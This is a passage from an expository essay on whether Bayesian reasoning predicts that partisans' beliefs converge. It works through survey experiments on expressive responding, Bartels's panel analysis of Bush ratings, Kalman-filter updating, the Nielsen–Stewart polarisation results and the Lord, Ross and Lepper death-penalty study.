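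Suppose the news carries 100 messages in favour of a Republican president and 100 against. An inattentive Republican hears 20 of each and accepts 16 of the favourable ones and 14 of the unfavourable ones, so about 53% of the accepted messages are favourable. An attentive Republican hears 90 of each and accepts 72 of the favourable ones but only 18 of the unfavourable ones, so 80% are favourable. If Democrats accept the opposite mix, the gap between the parties in the favourable share is about 7 points among the inattentive and 60 points among the attentive.

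In Zaller's account, attention divides people only when political leaders are divided. Early in the Vietnam War, when leaders in both parties mostly supported it, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives were both more likely to support it than inattentive people were. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals and conservatives had split too.

In Bayesian terms, someone who rejects a message treats it as having a likelihood ratio close to 1. This may be a mistake, or it may be reasonable if the source has been unreliable before. Zaller's theory explains who ends up divided but doesn't settle whether they reasoned badly.

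Burden and Hillygus attribute the growing gaps to biased processing of information, but differences in values could also explain them. A thermometer rating measures how much someone likes a president, so the same facts can push the ratings of voters with different values apart, as in Gerber and Green's example of the death penalty. Well-informed voters learn more about what a president has done, so their ratings should move furthest apart even if they agree on every fact.

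Findings on factual beliefs are more mixed. In *The Perception Gap* (2019), Daniel Yudkin, Stephen Hawkins and Tim Dixon asked Americans to estimate how many people in the opposing party held various views. People who followed the news most of the time were nearly three times as inaccurate as those who followed it only now and then. This correlation doesn't show that the news misled them, because strong partisans follow more news and might have had a distorted view of their opponents anyway.

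The economists Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat (2024) found much less division over the news itself. They asked 15,000 Americans across 11 monthly surveys to tell true political news stories from fake ones. When shown one of each, 47% confidently chose the true story, 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the rest were unsure. People did somewhat better when the true story suited their party, but the differences associated with age, education and income were up to ten times larger.

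Partisans may know about many of the same events and still draw different conclusions from them. Persuasion's *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds* cites research in which people usually update their beliefs when they see factual evidence, even when it goes against their own side, but argues that they can agree on verifiable facts and still disagree about what those facts mean.

### Paying people for correct answers

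Some of the factual disagreement in surveys may not be real. Shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowd there and the larger crowd at Obama's inauguration in 2009, and asked which photograph had more people in it. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. The difference was easy to see, so many of them probably recognised the photographs and gave the answer that supported their side rather than the one they believed, which is called *expressive responding*.

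If some people give answers they don't believe, paying them to be accurate should change what they say. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this with two nationally representative samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. In 2004 the researchers offered a random group $1 for every correct answer. In 2008 they offered one third of the sample $2, and showed another third a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important to the research. A time limit on each question made it hard to look up the answers.

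Both the money and the message significantly reduced the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' answers. Neither gave people new information about the economy, so the change must have come from how they answered. The effect of the message is especially informative because respondents lost no money by ignoring it. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as opinion questions unless something motivates them not to.

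Some people who changed their answer had been sincere. In 2008 the median person spent 9 seconds on the introductory screen in the ordinary survey, 22 seconds on the screen with the message about accuracy, and 30 seconds on the screen that offered money. Motivated respondents may also have thought harder about the questions. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might quickly guess that it is high because a Republican is president, and believe the guess. With more reason to be careful, the same person might realise that this is a poor way to estimate the rate.

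Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran two similar experiments for *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. In the first, each correct answer improved a participant's chance of winning a $200 gift certificate, which reduced the gap between the parties by about 55%. In the second, participants received small payments for correct answers, which reduced the gap by about 60%. Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* quotes both percentages from the paper.

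The second experiment also included a group who could earn a smaller payment for answering "don't know". Suppose a correct answer pays $1 and a participant has no idea which of four options is right. Each option has an expected value of 25 cents, so the participant loses nothing by choosing the one that makes their party look good. A guaranteed 30 cents for "don't know" gives them a reason not to guess. In this group, the gap between the parties was about 80% smaller than among unpaid participants. Much of the original disagreement had therefore come from people who knew they didn't know the answer. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf between the parties' factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

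A later review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), also concludes that partisans' different answers often do not reflect sincere differences in belief. Other researchers think this conclusion is too strong. One problem is that paying respondents for correct answers rewards whatever answer the researchers count as correct. Someone who believes the government falsifies its unemployment figures may give the official number to earn a dollar without believing it, so the payment hides a real disagreement.

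Several studies have found little expressive responding on more emotive questions. Adam Berinsky (2018) studied people who endorsed political rumours, such as the false claim that Obama is a Muslim, and found that few were giving answers they did not believe. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair (2024) reached a similar conclusion about Republicans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) let people look up information before answering and paid some of them for accurate answers. Even the partisans who were paid preferred sources that suited their side, and much of the gap between the parties remained.

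The two groups of studies asked about different kinds of facts. Few people know the federal debt or the poverty rate. In the experiments by Prior and colleagues, fewer than 3% of respondents came within one percentage point of the poverty rate. People who have no real belief about a statistic can easily give their party's answer, then abandon it when offered a dollar for a correct one. Someone who has spent months hearing that an election was stolen has probably formed a real opinion about it. Expressive responding therefore probably explains much of the disagreement about economic statistics, but less of the disagreement about prominent political controversies.

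Bet On It raises a different objection, that real elections are more like the surveys without payments because nobody pays voters to be right about the deficit. If they vote according to their party's version of events, their private knowledge of the true figure may have little effect on politics. This is a good reason to worry about expressive responding, but it does not affect the convergence argument, which is about what people believe.

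### Changed minds or changed parties

The gap between two parties can also grow without anyone changing their mind about an issue. Suppose a country has 50 Republican and 50 Democratic voters, and half of the 100 accept a claim about immigration.

| | Republicans who accept the claim | Democrats who accept the claim | Gap | All voters who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 points | 50 of 100 |
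| After | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 80 points | 50 of 100 |

Between the two surveys, 15 Democrats who accepted the claim became Republicans, and 15 Republicans who rejected it became Democrats. The gap between the parties quadrupled, although none of the 100 people changed their opinion of the claim. Political scientists call this *sorting*. It does not conflict with the convergence theorems, because they don't predict which party people belong to.

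In 2008, Morris Fiorina and Samuel Abrams argued that sorting explained most of the apparent polarisation of the American public. In their view, politicians and activists had moved apart, while most ordinary voters had stayed fairly moderate but become better matched to their parties. The same year, Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders argued that the public had itself become more polarised. They found that the divisions extended well beyond a small group of activists and were deepest among the people most interested and involved in politics.

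Part of the dispute was about measurement. Abramowitz and Saunders combined people's answers on several issues into one scale from liberal to conservative. For example, a seven-question scale might count each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. Someone who gives mildly conservative answers to all seven questions would score +7, the most extreme score possible, while someone with four strongly conservative views and three strongly liberal ones would score only +1. If more people score near the ends of such a scale, their opinions may have become more consistent across issues (issue alignment) without becoming more extreme. Fiorina and Abrams made this criticism, but Abramowitz and Saunders saw growing consistency as an important part of polarisation.

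As Danenberg notes, researchers broadly accept that strong partisans have polarised much as politicians have, and the remaining dispute is about the general public. Strong partisans are also the most likely to follow the news, so the puzzle of why their opinions don't converge remains even if Fiorina and Abrams are right about everyone else.

The growing number of independents also complicates the comparison. A record 45% of American adults identified as independents in 2025, according to Semafor's *Record number of Americans identify as independents* (2026). If moderates stop calling themselves Republicans or Democrats, the remaining members of each party will be more extreme on average, even if nobody's opinions have changed. Gallup's study of 24 issues reduces this problem by counting independents who lean towards a party with that party, but it cannot rule out that people switched parties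 to match their opinions.

Sorting also can't explain why support for same-sex marriage rose in both parties in that study, because it moves people between parties without changing the total number who hold an opinion. Many Americans must have changed their minds, or younger people with different views must have replaced older ones. On immigration, where the parties moved in opposite directions, some people may have changed their opinions and others their party.

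Overall opinion in a country can stay the same even if many people change their minds. In the example above, the 30 voters could have kept their parties and changed their opinions instead, 15 in each direction, and the table would look the same. Gallup interviews different people each time, so its figures can't be used to tell which happened. That requires a panel survey, which records the party and opinions of the same people each time.

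## Different starting beliefs and how fast they should fade

A panel survey can show how far each person's opinion moved between interviews, but judging whether it moved far enough requires a standard for how quickly a prior should give way to evidence. Political scientists usually take that standard from a model of someone estimating a quantity, such as the percentage by which a policing scheme cut burglary, or how well a president is running the economy. The model needs a best guess and a measure of how sure the person is of it, whereas a single probability is enough to describe belief in a claim that is either true or false.

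### Averaging the prior with the evidence

In this model, each person's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the bell curve of introductory statistics. The centre of the curve, its mean, is the best guess, and its variance measures the person's uncertainty. Statisticians call 1 divided by the variance the *precision*, so a confident person's beliefs have a high precision. A report supplies a number, x, equal to the true quantity plus a random error, and the error follows a bell curve whose variance everyone knows. Bayes' rule then gives a new normal distribution:

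posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + report precision × x) ÷ (prior precision + report precision)

posterior precision = prior precision + report precision

The posterior mean is therefore an average of the prior mean and the report, weighted by precision. Gerber and Green apply these formulas to a voter judging a politician's honesty. A thorough and credible investigation has a very small variance, so it moves the voter's estimate nearly all the way to its finding, whereas a count of rumours has a large variance and barely changes the estimate.

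Suppose Ann's best guess is that the policing scheme had no effect on burglary, and Ben's is that it cut burglary by 12%. Each prior has a variance of 16, so Ann and Ben are each about 95% sure that the truth lies within 8 points of their guess. A study whose error also has a variance of 16 then finds a cut of 6%. Because the study is as precise as their priors, each of them moves halfway to its estimate, Ann to 3% and Ben to 9%, and the gap between them falls from 12 points to 6.

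Suppose the study had found 30% instead. Ann would move to 15% and Ben to 21%. Both new estimates would be higher than either starting estimate, and the gap would again be 6 points.

The algebra is short. Let w be the share of the weight that goes to the prior, which is the prior precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. If Ann starts at a and Ben at b, Ann ends at wa + (1 − w)x and Ben at wb + (1 − w)x. Subtracting one from the other removes x and leaves

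new gap = w × old gap

Since w is less than 1, the gap always shrinks. How much it shrinks depends on how precise the report is compared with the priors, not on what the report says. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, makes this result central to an argument about partisan bias.

Each report in a long series closes less of the gap than the one before, because Ann and Ben grow more confident as they learn. If every report is as precise as their priors, the gap falls to half its original size after one report, a third after two and a quarter after three. If their priors are ten times as precise as a single report, it takes ten reports to halve the gap and ninety to cut it to a tenth. People whose views of the parties rest on decades of experience should therefore come only slightly closer in a year, even if they interpret that year's news perfectly.

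### When one person is more confident

The report cancels out of the gap between Ann's and Ben's estimates only because they give it the same weight. Suppose instead that Ann's best guess is 0 with a variance of 0.1, Ben's is 1 with a variance of 1, and the report's estimate is 3 with a variance of 1. Ann's precision (1 divided by the variance) is 10 and the report's is 1, so she moves to (10 × 0 + 1 × 3) ÷ 11, or about 0.27. Ben moves to (1 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ 2, which is 2. Both have moved towards the evidence, but the gap has grown from 1 to about 1.73.

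If more reports of the same precision arrive and average 3, the gap goes on growing for a while before it closes.

| Reports so far | Ann's best guess | Ben's best guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 17 | 1.89 | 2.89 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 0.25 |

The gap returns to its original size only after seventeen reports. Ann was only more certain of her view when the reports began, but a researcher who interviewed the two of them then and again after ten reports would find them further apart, and might well conclude that she was resisting the evidence.

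When people differ in confidence, the change in the gap also depends on the content of the report. A first report of 0.5 would have shrunk the gap to 0.70. In this example, the gap widens if the report is above about 1.22, because Ben, who is less confident, then moves up more than Ann does. It also widens if the report is so far below zero that Ben passes Ann and ends up well below her. Even when the gap widens, the two never move in opposite directions away from each other, because everybody in this model moves towards the report. If the report lies between two people, they move towards each other, and if it lies to one side of both, they move in the same direction.

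*Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which two decision makers receive the same stream of noisy information. The gap between their beliefs shrinks on average but can widen along the way. The paper concludes that behaviour that looks like confirmation bias is much closer to Bayesian reasoning than researchers often assume.

Real voters differ in how confident they are, if only because some have followed politics for longer. A recession that changes a first-time voter's mind may hardly affect someone who has lived through six. *A Generational Model of Political Learning* applies this idea to American party loyalties between 1952 and 2008. In its model, people of different ages can give different weights to the same political shock, so each generation's views develop differently.

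### The dispute over parallel movement

In 1960 Angus Campbell and three coauthors argued in *The American Voter* that party loyalty "raises a perceptual screen" through which people tend to see what favours their own side. Gerber and Green tested this idea against the Bayesian model. They represent selective perception by a number α smaller than 1. When a report contains bad news of size x about a partisan's own side, the partisan registers only αx, while supporters of the other party register all of it. News that hurts one party should then widen the gap between the two groups. Gerber and Green argue that unbiased learners who start with similar amounts of information should move in the same direction and to about the same extent.

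They then found that presidential approval among Democrats, Republicans and independents moved together, sometimes by a lot. In a passage Bartels quotes, they saw "only the faintest traces of selective perception" in these trends. They also cited the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who had found that the opinions of opposing social and ideological groups seldom polarise.

Bartels replied that parallel movement is evidence against unbiased learning, writing that "it is failure to converge that requires explanation". How far a Bayesian moves depends on how far the report is from their prior guess, and Democrats and Republicans start at different distances from the report. If they are equally confident and read the report the same way, they must end up closer together.

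Bias can produce parallel lines. For example, a Republican voter scores a Republican senator's corruption at 0, and a Democratic voter scores it at 2. A report then puts it at 6, and both voters give their priors and the report equal weight. Without bias, the Republican moves to 3 and the Democrat to 4, so the gap halves. If the Republican registers only two-thirds of the bad news, the 6 looks like a 4, and the Republican moves to 2 while the Democrat still moves to 4. Both have then moved by 2 points, as Gerber and Green's description of unbiased learning requires, but only because the Republican discounted the report.

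The one exception Bartels allows is when the report is extremely far from both groups' priors. Both groups will then move a long way, and the convergence between them will be small by comparison and easy to miss on a graph.

Bartels is right about the algebra. In Gerber and Green's formula, the size of each person's shift depends on the distance between that person's prior guess and the new information, so the formula doesn't imply the equal shifts they predict. But Bartels's correction assumes that the two sides are equally confident and that what they are estimating stays the same.

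### The gap over George H. W. Bush's economic record

Bartels tested for bias with panel surveys from the American National Election Studies, which asked the same people about President George H. W. Bush in autumn 1990, summer 1991 and autumn 1992. Average ratings of his economic policy rose slightly from 1990 to 1991 and fell sharply by 1992, among both strong Republicans and strong Democrats. On a scale from −1 (strong disapproval) to +1 (strong approval), the gap between the two groups was .73 in 1990, .84 in 1991 and .83 in 1992. Gerber and Green had described this kind of parallel movement.

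To estimate how far the gap should have closed, Bartels fitted an equation modelled on the formula for the posterior mean:

later rating = α + β × party + λ × earlier rating + error

Here λ is the weight on the prior. The other terms stand in for the new information, with α (no longer Gerber and Green's discount) for the part that affected everyone and β for the part that depended on party. Party runs from −1 for strong Democrats to +1 for strong Republicans. If everyone drew the same lessons from the same events, β should be zero. Survey answers measure opinions imprecisely, so the party term might pick up some of what people really thought in the earlier interview. Bartels used a form of regression that corrects for this error.

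From 1991 to 1992, λ was .622, α was −.538 and β was .155, with a standard error of .044. New information therefore contributed −.383 to a strong Republican's rating and −.693 to a strong Democrat's. The estimates reproduce the observed 1992 gap almost exactly. Multiplying the 1991 gap of .84 by .622 leaves .52, and the difference between the two groups' new information adds .31, making .83.

Bartels then simulated what would have happened without the partisan term. In the first period λ was .874, so the gap should have fallen from .73 to about .64 by 1991, then to .40 by 1992. The gap Bartels observed in 1992 was more than twice as large as the simulated one.

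Unequal confidence is a poor explanation for the difference. Dividing α by 1 − λ gives the value of the new information on the rating scale, which was about +1.08 in the first period and −1.42 in the second. Democrats started further from the good news of the first period, so they should have moved more than Republicans, but they moved less. Greater confidence among Democrats could explain that. In the second period, Republicans started further from the bad news but moved only as much as Democrats, so Republicans would have to have been more confident. The more confident party would therefore have had to change within two years, and each time it would have had to be the party that the news didn't favor.

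Bartels repeated the analysis for other ratings of Bush, and for ratings of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan in a 1980 panel. Of 92 estimates of the partisan term, 83 had the sign that partisan bias predicts. This is a strong pattern, but there is less evidence than a count of 92 implies, because the estimates come from two groups of respondents and 24 of them repeat the analysis of a Bush question for only the better-informed or less-informed half of the sample. Some estimates are also tiny. For ratings of Carter's handling of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan between June and September 1980, the partisan term was .027, with a standard error of .030.

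Zaller's theory is that attentive partisans are better at resisting unwelcome messages. Bartels compared better-informed and less-informed people and found roughly equal partisan effects in the two groups from 1991 to 1992. Averaged over both periods, though, the partisan term for ratings of Bush's performance was .147 among the better informed and .055 among the less informed. The direction of this difference fits Zaller's theory, but the standard errors are large enough that it may be due to chance.

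### What the partisan term measures

Gerber and Green could object, based on their point about tastes, that Bush's policies may simply have suited Republicans better. Bartels answered with cases in which differences in taste are hard to imagine. In 1980, for example, supporters of each party increasingly saw their own candidate as the more "knowledgeable" one. Tastes could explain this only if the parties disagreed about what it means to be knowledgeable and each candidate happened to match his own party's idea of it more closely as the election approached.

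The objection doesn't apply to questions about plain facts. In 1988, respondents in the same series of surveys were asked whether inflation had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%.

| Answer about inflation, 1980 to 1988 | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or much worse | More than 50% | 13% |
| Much better | Fewer than 8% | 47% |

Some respondents may have confused inflation with the level of prices, which had risen, but that mistake should have been about equally common in both parties. The parties also disagreed about unemployment, though they gave nearly identical answers about defence spending and the budget deficit. In 2000, after eight years of a Democratic president, the bias reversed, and Republicans were gloomier than Democrats about the economy, although even most strong Republicans said it had improved.

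Respondents lost nothing by answering wrongly, and the later experiments with payments suggest that many of their answers were guesses or expressions of party support. The 1988 figures are therefore good evidence that partisans answered differently, but weaker evidence that half of all strong Democrats really believed inflation had risen.

Even where the answers are sincere, β cannot show what caused the difference. It would be positive if Republicans and Democrats saw the same news and one side discounted it, or if they watched different channels and each side perfectly took in what it saw. Bartels mentions both possibilities and concludes only that party loyalty influences people's perceptions "whatever the mechanism".

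A third possibility is that people disagree about what the news implies. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill 2017) points out that panel studies like Bartels's assume that every respondent attaches the same likelihoods to the same events. Unless researchers measure or assume these likelihoods, they can reconcile any pattern of opinion change with Bayes' rule.

Hill's solution was an experiment in which the likelihoods were known. Participants gave a probability for a political statement and then received a series of computer-generated signals about whether it was true. They knew that each signal was right three times out of four, so the likelihood ratio was 3 for a "true" signal and 1/3 for a "false" one. Small payments encouraged them to report their probabilities honestly. On average they updated about 73% as much as Bayes' rule requires, measured in log odds. At that rate, someone starting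 at 0.50 would move to 0.69 after one "true" signal, instead of the correct 0.75.

Participants gave almost exactly the right weight to signals that agreed with their initial beliefs and too little weight to signals that disagreed. Despite this modest bias, people with opposite starting beliefs converged on the truth. Party supporters were no more biased than independents. Hill's signals were much simpler than news, and nobody had a reason to distrust them. The experiment suggests that partisans can update reasonably well when the meaning of the evidence is beyond dispute. This makes it more likely that Bartels's partisan term reflects disagreement about what news means, or differences in what news people see.

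Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, try to separate rational from motivated learning by varying the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian should reach the same final belief from the same information in any order. If learning a party's position first changes how people process later information, their final beliefs will depend on the order.

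Bartels disagreed with Gerber and Green partly over the word "bias". Gerber and Green argue that a Democrat who finds evidence of a Democratic scandal less credible than a Republican does may be reasoning correctly from different prior beliefs. Bartels agrees that this may be rational but still calls it bias, and accuses them of conflating "Bayesian", "unbiased" and "rational". His extreme case is committed communists who interpreted the Hungarian revolt of 1956 according to the party line. Their beliefs may have been perfectly consistent with Bayes' rule and still close to delusion.

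### When the quantity itself changes

The political scientist John Bullock challenged Bartels's benchmark in 2009. He argued that "learning need not create agreement among Bayesians" and that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He added that most partisans are not Bayesians, but that their reactions to new information are surprisingly close to the Bayesian ideal.

The gap between Ann and Ben could grow for a time because they were unequally confident, but enough shared reports always closed it when the quantity they were estimating was fixed. A president's performance can change from year to year, and the weights in Bartels's regressions suggest that the public understood this. When the quantity is fixed and the reports are of steady quality, the weight on the prior should rise as people learn more, but for Bush's economic policy it fell from .874 to .622.

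The standard method for tracking a moving quantity is the *Kalman filter*, which engineers use to follow aircraft. According to graduate students' notes on Wikisum, titled *Gerber and Green*, Gerber and Green used it in a 1998 paper on how partisan attitudes change. Before each new report, a person increases the variance of their beliefs to allow for the chance that the quantity has changed. They then average the prior with the report as before. Because they add uncertainty each time, new reports never lose their influence.

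Suppose reports have a variance of 1, Ann and Ben each have a variance of 1 just before the first report, and both add 0.5 to their variance between reports. Averaging in a report cuts their variance to 0.5, and adding 0.5 brings it back to 1, so each report gets half of the weight and the gap between their estimates halves every time. After ten reports, the gap is about a thousandth of its original size, compared with an eleventh if the quantity were fixed. A changing quantity therefore speeds up convergence if people agree on how it changes, because their original opinions lose weight faster.

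The result is very different if they disagree about how it changes. Suppose Ann and Ben begin with identical estimates, but Ann expects no change between reports while Ben expects an improvement of 1 point each time, perhaps because he has more faith in the government. Just before the next report, Ben's estimate is 1 point higher than Ann's, and the report halves this gap to 0.5. Ben then expects another 1-point improvement, which widens the gap to 1.5, and the next report cuts it to 0.75. The gap is 0.875 after the report after that, then 0.94, and it gradually approaches 1. Ann and Ben therefore never return to agreement, even though they see the same reports.

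They could also disagree about how often the quantity changes. Someone who thinks conditions change often gives new reports a lot of weight, while someone who thinks they are stable treats most surprising reports as noise. Each real change then opens a gap between their estimates, which closes slowly until the next change reopens it.

This could in principle explain the constant gap in ratings of Bush, but the disagreement would have to be very large. With the weights that Bartels estimated for 1991 to 1992, keeping the gap at .83 requires strong Republicans and strong Democrats to differ by half a point, a quarter of the whole scale, in how they expected Bush's performance to change between the two surveys. Differences in the news they saw, or in what they took it to mean, seem likely to explain at least part of why the gap persisted.

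If Ben is wrong about the trend, his disagreement with Ann lasts only because he is certain of it. The reports will keep coming in lower than he forecast. Someone who was only fairly confident of an improvement would notice this and revise the forecast, and the gap with Ann would close.

Bullock's "never" is right in a narrow sense, because some combination of confidence, expectations and likelihoods will make any disagreement consistent with Bayes' rule. But some combinations are more believable than others, and the data can count against a particular one, as the Bush ratings count against unequal confidence. Bartels's benchmark is best treated as showing how fast opinions should converge under simple conditions. When they don't converge that fast, the next step is to find out which condition didn't hold.

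### Priors that rule things out

A prior of zero never fades, and it can also end agreement on other questions. Nielsen and Stewart give an example that works like a bet. It pays out if a fair coin lands heads and the policing scheme worked, or if the coin lands tails and the scheme failed. Ann gives zero probability to the scheme having worked, and Ben is certain that it did. Before the toss, they agree that the bet has a 1/2 chance of paying out. If the coin lands heads, Ann's probability of a payout drops to 0 and Ben's rises to 1, and no later evidence can change either.

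The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees convergence when absolute continuity holds. Nielsen and Stewart wanted to know what happens when it holds only partly. Any set of probabilities, such as Ann's, can be split into two parts by comparison with Ben's:

Ann's probabilities = δ × (a part compatible with Ben's) + (1 − δ) × (a part that Ben has ruled out)

The first part is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's probabilities. The second puts all its weight on an event that Ben gives probability zero. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the *degree of absolute continuity*.

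Their Consensus-or-Polarization Law covers two people, Ann and Ben, who share a growing stream of evidence, where Ben can learn anything that Ann can and the evidence would eventually settle every question they have opinions about. Ann must then give probability δ to the total variation distance between their opinions shrinking to 0, and probability 1 − δ to it growing to 1. She gives zero probability to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth. If δ is 1, the law reduces to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

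For example, Ann and Ben might watch repeated flips of a coin of unknown bias. Ben spreads his probability smoothly over every possible bias, so he gives zero probability to the coin being exactly fair. Ann gives 0.3 to its being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.7 as Ben does. Her degree of absolute continuity with respect to Ben is therefore 0.7. If the coin is biased, Ann will learn this from the flips, and the two will converge. If it is fair, Ann will become nearly certain that it is, while Ben's probability for exact fairness will stay at zero. Ann therefore gives a 30% chance to ending up as far from Ben as two people can be, while Ben gives this no chance because it can happen only if the coin is exactly fair.

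"Polarisation" in this sense can be harmless. If the coin is fair, Ben will become convinced that its bias is extremely close to 1/2, and his forecast of the next flip will be almost the same as Ann's. Although they disagree completely about whether the coin is exactly fair, they agree about nearly everything anyone could bet on in practice. The law also doesn't show how likely such cases are in politics, where the assumption that evidence eventually settles every question often fails.

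Whether the law damages the case for convergence depends on whether rational people must satisfy absolute continuity. One argument that they must starts from *regularity*, the rule that a person should give some positive probability to everything possible. Many philosophers support this rule, and when there are only a few possibilities, it seems to forbid only dogmatism. Two people who both followed it would satisfy absolute continuity.

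Nielsen and Stewart reply that nobody can give every possibility a positive probability when there are too many of them. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. All those with a positive probability therefore fit on a numbered list. The possible biases of a coin, or the exact points where a dart might land, do not fit on such a list, even an endless one, so almost all of them must get a probability of zero. Two reasonable people may assign zero to different possibilities.

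They also object that absolute continuity is a relation between two people's probabilities, so a rule requiring it would have to specify whose probabilities everyone else's should be compatible with, and nobody is an obvious choice. Requiring people to match their probabilities to known chances, such as those of a fair die, doesn't help much because it settles only a small fraction of anyone's opinions.

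Earman suggested that assigning probability zero to the same propositions might be part of what makes a group of researchers a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this would make agreement within the community true by definition and leave open whether any real group of scientists fits that definition. They conclude that the guarantee of consensus depends on an assumption that rationality does not require.

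The case against assigning zero probability is stronger than this conclusion suggests when a question has only a few possible answers. Someone who gives zero probability to a recession having occurred, or to their candidate having lost an election, has decided in advance to ignore whatever evidence turns up, and cannot justify this by saying there were too many possibilities to cover.

Such people are hard to identify from surveys, because a tiny prior looks like zero until enough evidence arrives. A person who starts at one in a billion reaches even odds after thirty net reports with a likelihood ratio of 2, or about 425 with a ratio of 1.05. On some of the topics that panel surveys cover, literal zeros are probably rare. Strong Republicans rated Bush's handling of the economy much lower in 1992 than in 1991, which they could not have done if they had ruled out that he was managing it badly.

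## When the same evidence supports opposite conclusions

In the averaging model, everybody moves towards the report, so the model can't explain two groups moving apart after reading the same thing. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reported an experiment in which this seemed to happen. Psychologists have often cited the experiment as evidence that people reason irrationally.

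### The death-penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favor and half opposed (Guess and Coppock 2020, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*).

Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. One study compared different states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion and which study came first. For each study, students first read a card with the result. They then read about the method, criticisms of it, and replies to those criticisms. At both stages they rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to +8. They also rated the quality of each study.

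| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters murder | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Each group thought that the study supporting its original view was better and said that the two studies together had strengthened that view. The convergence argument applies only to the last row, because support for the death penalty also depends on values.

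The result cards alone moved both groups in the same direction. The finding of deterrence moved supporters up by 1.9 and opponents up by 0.7, while the opposite finding moved supporters down by 0.9 and opponents down by 1.6. The groups moved in opposite directions only after they had read the details and criticisms. Supporters then reported a change of +0.7 even for the study that had found no deterrence.

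Lord and colleagues thought it reasonable to doubt a study with a surprising conclusion, such as a report of a herbal cure for cancer, and so to trust one study more than the other. But they called it a "sin" to then use the favoured study to strengthen the belief that had made it look better. In a 1982 passage that Jern and colleagues quote, Ross and the psychologist Craig Anderson went further, writing that the students' behaviour was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable", where a normative strategy is one that a rational person ought to follow.

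A weak point in the experiment is that it measured change by asking students how far their views had moved, not by comparing their answers before and after. Someone who remembers disliking one of the studies may report a shift that never happened. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found polarisation on capital punishment in reported change. According to Guess and Coppock, no repeat of the experiment that compared answers from before and after has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation after mixed evidence is real but infrequent.

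When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people, participants reported even larger changes in their beliefs about deterrence, +2.8 among supporters and −3.5 among opponents. Comparing their answers from before and after gave a different result. Guess and Coppock also point out that the original experiment had no control group. When they randomly varied which studies people read, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence.

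It is therefore doubtful that the Stanford students' beliefs diverged. Ross and Anderson's verdict is a separate matter because it is about what a rational person could do, and it is wrong.

### How one report can have two likelihood ratios

A theorem by Nielsen and Stewart states exactly when divergence occurs. Take two people who both give a claim A a probability above 0 and below 1, with the first person's no higher than the second's. Evidence E makes them diverge if and only if

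P₁(E | A) / P₁(E | not-A) < 1 < P₂(E | A) / P₂(E | not-A)

The proof takes only a little algebra, but it is harder to see how two sensible people could have such different ratios for the same evidence. One way this can happen is that the evidence depends on something besides the claim.

Jern and colleagues give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones in a faculty lounge. Two passers-by, here called Ann and Ben, wonder which player is stronger. Both can see that White is ahead. Ann thinks that Smith is playing White, so she becomes more confident in Smith. Ben thinks that Smith is playing Black, so he becomes more confident in Jones.

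Suppose the stronger player is ahead 70% of the time, whichever colour they play. Ann is 90% sure that Smith has White. If Smith is stronger, her probability that White is ahead is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If Jones is stronger, it is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Her likelihood ratio in favour of Smith is therefore 1.94. Ben is 90% sure that Smith has Black, so his ratio is 0.52. If Ann starts with a probability of 0.60 that Smith is stronger and Ben starts with 0.40, learning that White is ahead moves Ann to 0.74 and Ben to 0.26.

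Ann and Ben agree completely about how chess skill affects a game. If someone told them that Smith had White, they would both use a ratio of 2.33 and become more confident in Smith.

More evidence of the original kind would not help them agree. Suppose Smith and Jones play hundreds of games without ever swapping colours, and Ann and Ben learn only that White was ahead in 70% of them. The stronger player has White, but that could be Smith or Jones. Both explanations give every result the same probability, so the results can't distinguish between them, which is an identification failure. Ann's probability that Smith is stronger settles at about 0.93 and Ben's at about 0.07. Neither has made a mistake, and they will stay that far apart until they learn something about who played which colour.

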